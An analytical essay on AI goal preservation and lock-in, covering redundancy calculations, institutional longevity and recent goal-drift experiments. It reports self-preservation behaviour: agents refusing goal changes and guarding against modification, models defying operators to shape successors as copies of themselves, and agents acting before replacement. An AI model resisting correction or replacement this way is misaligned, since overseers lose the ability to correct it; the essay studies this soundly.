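An agent judges a proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now. Suppose a forestry agent wants as many old oaks as possible, and someone offers to make it want pines instead. After the change, it would cut down the oaks and be satisfied with the result. But it has to decide while it still wants oaks, and by that goal losing them would be very bad. It will refuse, and it may also take precautions against being changed without its consent.

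This reasoning applies only to an agent that has a definite goal, can foresee what changing it would do, and acts on what it foresees. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become more like this because they would clarify their goals. He also allowed for exceptions, and threats from rivals can create one. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a criminal AI system might agree to add respect for the law to its goals to avoid imprisonment. An agent that nobody can threaten doesn't need such bargains, so the argument is stronger for Bostrom's singleton than for a system with rivals.

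An AI could also want to keep a goal and be unable to. Many people sincerely promise to stay faithful to something for life and later break the promise.

### The case for lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AI would supply the missing ability. *Lock-in* is a state in which some goal, value or institution stays in control for a very long time. They think AGI would make it technologically feasible for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has roughly four steps:

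1. Someone records a goal digitally in great detail. A digital record can stay exactly the same for as long as someone keeps copying it.
2. AI systems pursue the recorded goal competently. They don't age, so the institution never has to rely on a new generation that grew up with other ideas.
3. The systems keep many copies of the record and of themselves, compare them regularly and repair any that have changed.
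4. The institution becomes powerful enough to stop rivals from destroying it or changing its goal.

The first step is the best supported, because computers already copy files without errors. The second assumes that developers know how to give an AI system the goal they intend, or at least some definite goal. The fourth assumes much of what defines a singleton. Lock-in could be feasible and still be unlikely, because somebody would have to want it and then achieve it.

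Karnofsky relied on a similar idea when he argued that this century could affect life for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case and calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had no detailed technical report to cite, only informal notes by the physicist Riedel. Finnveden and colleagues have since written one, but the third step still depends on an assumption about how copies fail.

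### Five copies and one shared mistake

Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its goal. Each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and once a year the institution replaces the bad copies with good ones. It loses the goal only if all five fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 10 billion a year. Over 10,000 years, that adds up to about one in a million.

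Now add a single cause that can corrupt all five at once, with a chance of only one in 10,000 a year. The chance of losing the goal within 10,000 years becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. It would be the same with 5,000 copies, because extra copies protect only against independent failures.

| Yearly chance of losing every copy | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years |
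|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion (independent failures only) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | almost certain |

So the argument holds only if events that corrupt many copies at once are extremely rare. A faulty update could reach every copy at once, and so could an enemy who took over the repair system, which needs the power to overwrite any copy. Copies of one AI model would also share any hidden flaw from its training. No computer system has been kept running for even a century, so nobody has measured how often such failures happen over long periods.

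The institution could give its copies different hardware and independently designed software. But AI systems with different designs might interpret the goal differently even if none was damaged.

It is also easier to check a file than a judgement. A computer can calculate a short code from a file and detect almost any accidental change by calculating the code again. There is no comparable check on whether an AI system's decisions still serve the goal, so the copies might have to vote, like the copies of the language model that solved the Towers of Hanoi. If three of the five went wrong in the same way, they would outvote the other two and change them to match. With the same 1 per cent failure rate, at least three fail in the same year about once in 100,000 years, or about a 9 per cent chance over 10,000 years. Using 11 copies would cut the yearly chance of a majority failing to about one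 in 2 billion, but again only if they failed independently.

### The same words, read differently

Even a perfect record of a goal may not preserve the goal, because someone has to interpret the record. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. The wording hasn't changed, but in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that it forbids executing people for crimes they committed as children, which states had done for most of the previous two centuries.

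The best reply is that an institution could store the goal's text with an exact copy of the AI system that first accepted it, and restart the copy whenever a dispute arose over what the text meant. The copy would answer as it would have on the first day. No human institution has been able to do this, and it is a much better safeguard than a library of old court decisions.

But the restarted copy would know nothing of the intervening years. To judge a dispute in the year 5000, it would have to learn about the world of that time, and whoever taught it could influence its judgment by choosing what to explain. If it learned enough to understand the dispute fully, it might no longer think like the original.

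New knowledge can also show that the goal was ambiguous. An agent told to create as many human lives as possible would eventually have to decide whether a person run as software counts. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives assumes that such a person does. An agent that decided otherwise would build a very different future, though either agent could be sincerely trying to follow the instruction. The founders could settle such questions in advance, but only the ones they thought of.

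This objection is weaker for simple goals. An agent that wanted as many copies as possible of a particular molecule would have little to reinterpret. Finnveden and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that a wide variety of nuanced values could be preserved, and nuanced values leave much more room for interpretation.

Testers still have no standard criterion for telling a changed goal from a sensible adjustment, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). If an agent told to guard a bridge leaves it, the agent may be going to stop an attack further up the road, or it may have abandoned its orders. An institution that can't tell the difference won't reliably know which of its copies to repair.

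Designers also have a reason not to want a perfectly fixed goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, observes that an AI system certain of its goal has no reason to let people correct it, while one that is unsure has less reason to resist, because it might be wrong about the goal. A developer who followed this advice would build a system whose understanding of its goal was meant to change.

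### Successors and distant copies

An AI that never changed would be easy to copy but couldn't improve. An AI that wants a more capable successor has to trust something it may not fully understand. Self-Aware Systems argues that an agent has reason to spread out copies of itself, so that losing one matters less, but that it will still want to preserve itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

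The AI could test each successor before handing over control, but the tests might go wrong too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if a system revises its tests using results that earlier tests approved, it may reinforce their blind spots. A small error in the first round could then pass every later test.

A singleton might avoid the problem by refusing further upgrades once it had all the technology it needed, since it would have no rivals to overtake it. A system with rivals would have to keep upgrading to keep up with them, and each upgrade would risk changing its goal.

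Corrections from Earth would reach a distant settlement far too late, so each settlement would have to make its own yearly repairs, which the redundancy calculation assumes. It could keep its own five copies of the goal, but a single failure could corrupt them all. If 1,000 settlements each had a one in 10,000 chance of such a failure every year, about one would lose the goal every ten years at first, and only about 370 would still have it after 10,000 years.

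Whether that matters depends on what the settlements that lost the goal do. If they leave their neighbours alone, the goal survives in more than a third of the settlements. If they expand at the expense of the rest, the original agent will have created its own rivals. It could try to make the settlements that kept the goal strong enough to retake the others, but even at the speed of light, news of the change would take years or centuries to reach them.

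### How long human institutions have lasted

Human institutions provide the only evidence on whether a goal can be kept for centuries. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions founded by 1520 that still existed in recognisable form with similar functions. About 70 were universities, and the others included the Catholic Church and several parliaments.

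Such a list can mislead because it leaves out the institutions that disappeared. Suppose 10,000 institutions existed in 1520 and each had a 1 per cent chance of closing every year. About 66 would still exist after 500 years, and people might credit their traditions, although they had survived only by luck. After 1,000 years, we would expect none or one to remain.

An organization that survives may not keep the same purpose either. The Knights Hospitaller began by caring for sick pilgrims in Jerusalem in the eleventh century. They then became a military order, ruled Malta for more than 250 years, and now run medical and humanitarian projects. Someone who compared only their earliest work with their present work might conclude that their purpose had never changed.

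Japan's Ise Shrine is a closer parallel to digital copying. Since the late seventh century, builders have replaced its main buildings about every 20 years, which lets experienced carpenters teach the next generation. This has preserved the design for 1,300 years, although the wood rots. But the tradition depended on peace, and civil wars stopped the work for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries.

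A single cause can end many largely independent institutions, as happened to England's monasteries. There were about 800, mostly with their own land and leaders, so a fire or a bad abbot in one rarely harmed the others. Henry VIII closed them all between 1536 and 1540, and better record-keeping wouldn't have saved them.

AI systems would avoid some of these problems, since they don't die of old age or lose skills such as roof building. The human record is therefore a poor guide to the most an AI institution could achieve. It is better evidence that conquest and politics can end many careful institutions at once, which is why Finnveden and colleagues' argument depends on the AI institution controlling its rivals.

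### Goal drift in present-day agents

Researchers have also tested whether AI agents keep to a goal, though over hours or days. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News reports and emails from clients then pushed it towards the other goal, without directly ordering it to switch.

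The *goal drift* score was the amount by which this pressure reduced the share of the budget that went into the right stocks. An agent that invested 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it scored 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given an instruction to minimise emissions. Telling them to completely ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift.

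In another test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell those it already held.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause of the drift. They drifted more when the filler looked like their own earlier replies. This suggests that agents copy what they seem to have been doing, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

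Newer models do much better on the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except the old GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. But each model had only ten runs, or 300 steps in total. Even with no failures in 300 steps, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent a step, which would be far too high to keep a goal for centuries.

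Menon and colleagues then had newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. The instructions still stated the original goal, but several models continued with the wrong one. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original. A system that resists pressure by itself may therefore still pick up a predecessor's mistake, which matters for a goal that has to pass through many successors.

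Some goals also last better than others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with instructions favouring one value and code comments favouring the opposite one. When the instructions put speed before security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but was breaking them in all ten runs by the ninth task. It hardly drifted when the instructions favoured security. The values the model learned in training seem to have outlasted its users' instructions, so writing down a goal may be a weak way to preserve it if it conflicts with the model's training.

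Agents under less pressure keep to their goals well over longer jobs. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built video games from scratch, which typically took about three to eight hours and around 1,000 model calls. An AI reviewer judged that 96 to 100 per cent of the sampled actions still served the task. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely near the end, but nearly all its departures still served the goal. However, these judgements came from a language model, and nobody tried to change the agents' goals.

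An agent may also remember its goal but stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether agents would continue until they had finished a stated number of items, and found that even strong agents had trouble when the number was high. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent worked for ten days to reproduce a published research result but asked a person for help about two dozen times, and a thousand years is about 36,500 times as long as ten days.

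Two experiments tested what happens when AI systems can influence their own values or their successors'. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes coding agents that were given short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes or for caution. When the statement was restored before every session, a simple form of the error correction that lock-in needs, the values continued to affect performance. When agents could revise the statements, the differences in performance shrank. The values may have become more alike, but performance is only indirect evidence of that.

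In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), models could influence how a successor was built. The base models left that decision to the operator 96 per cent of the time. Versions trained to identify with their model family, a goal or a set of preferences went against the operator's instruction and made the successor a continuation of themselves 43 to 48 per cent of the time. So the behaviour Omohundro predicted can appear after fairly specific training, but it was rare in these base models. They are also a long way from the self-improving agents he had in mind, which might behave differently.

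### Would the agent wait?

An agent could keep its goal perfectly and still see no point in a thousand-year plan. Economists describe impatience with a *discount rate*, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year of delay. A benefit B that arrives after t years has a present value of

V = B / (1 + r)ᵗ

where r is the yearly rate. At 1 per cent, a benefit 1,000 years away is worth about one 21,000th of the same benefit today, so almost any nearer use of the resources would be better. At 0.01 per cent, it keeps about 90 per cent of its value. The two agents could have the same goal and the same abilities, but only the second would normally bother with the plan.

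A large enough reward can outweigh impatience for a while. If an agent valued each of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ possible lives equally, dividing their total value by 21,000 would hardly matter. But at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, all those lives together would be worth less than one present life if they were more than about 13,400 years away. Such an agent might settle nearby stars but would have no reason to send probes to other galaxies, because the journey would take millions of years.

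Risk favours quicker plans, as impatience does. An agent with a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed or losing its goal has only about one chance in 23,000 of still pursuing that goal after 1,000 years. Even if it doesn't care when the benefit arrives, it should prefer a quicker plan unless the benefit would still come without it. An agent therefore needs to be secure as well as patient to favour long plans. The shared failures in the redundancy calculation would make such plans less attractive as well as less likely to work.

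Bostrom assumes patience in his threshold argument, but present training methods don't clearly produce it. Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards for each step of delay. At 1 per cent a step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing, whether the steps take seconds or days. Developers of language models often leave out the discount, but they reward only what happens before the task ends.

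Patience might still come from the goal itself. An agent that wanted the largest possible number of oaks over the whole of history would have no reason to prefer this century's oaks to those of the year 5000. Competition might also favour patient agents. If two agents earned the same return on their wealth, and one spent 1 per cent of it every year while the other reinvested everything, the second would be about 23,000 times richer after 1,000 years, provided nobody took its savings.

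AI systems have a reason to be more patient than people because they needn't die of old age. But companies often replace their models within a year or two. A system that expected its successor to have different goals would have good reason to act before it was replaced, even if its own goal stretched over thousands of years.
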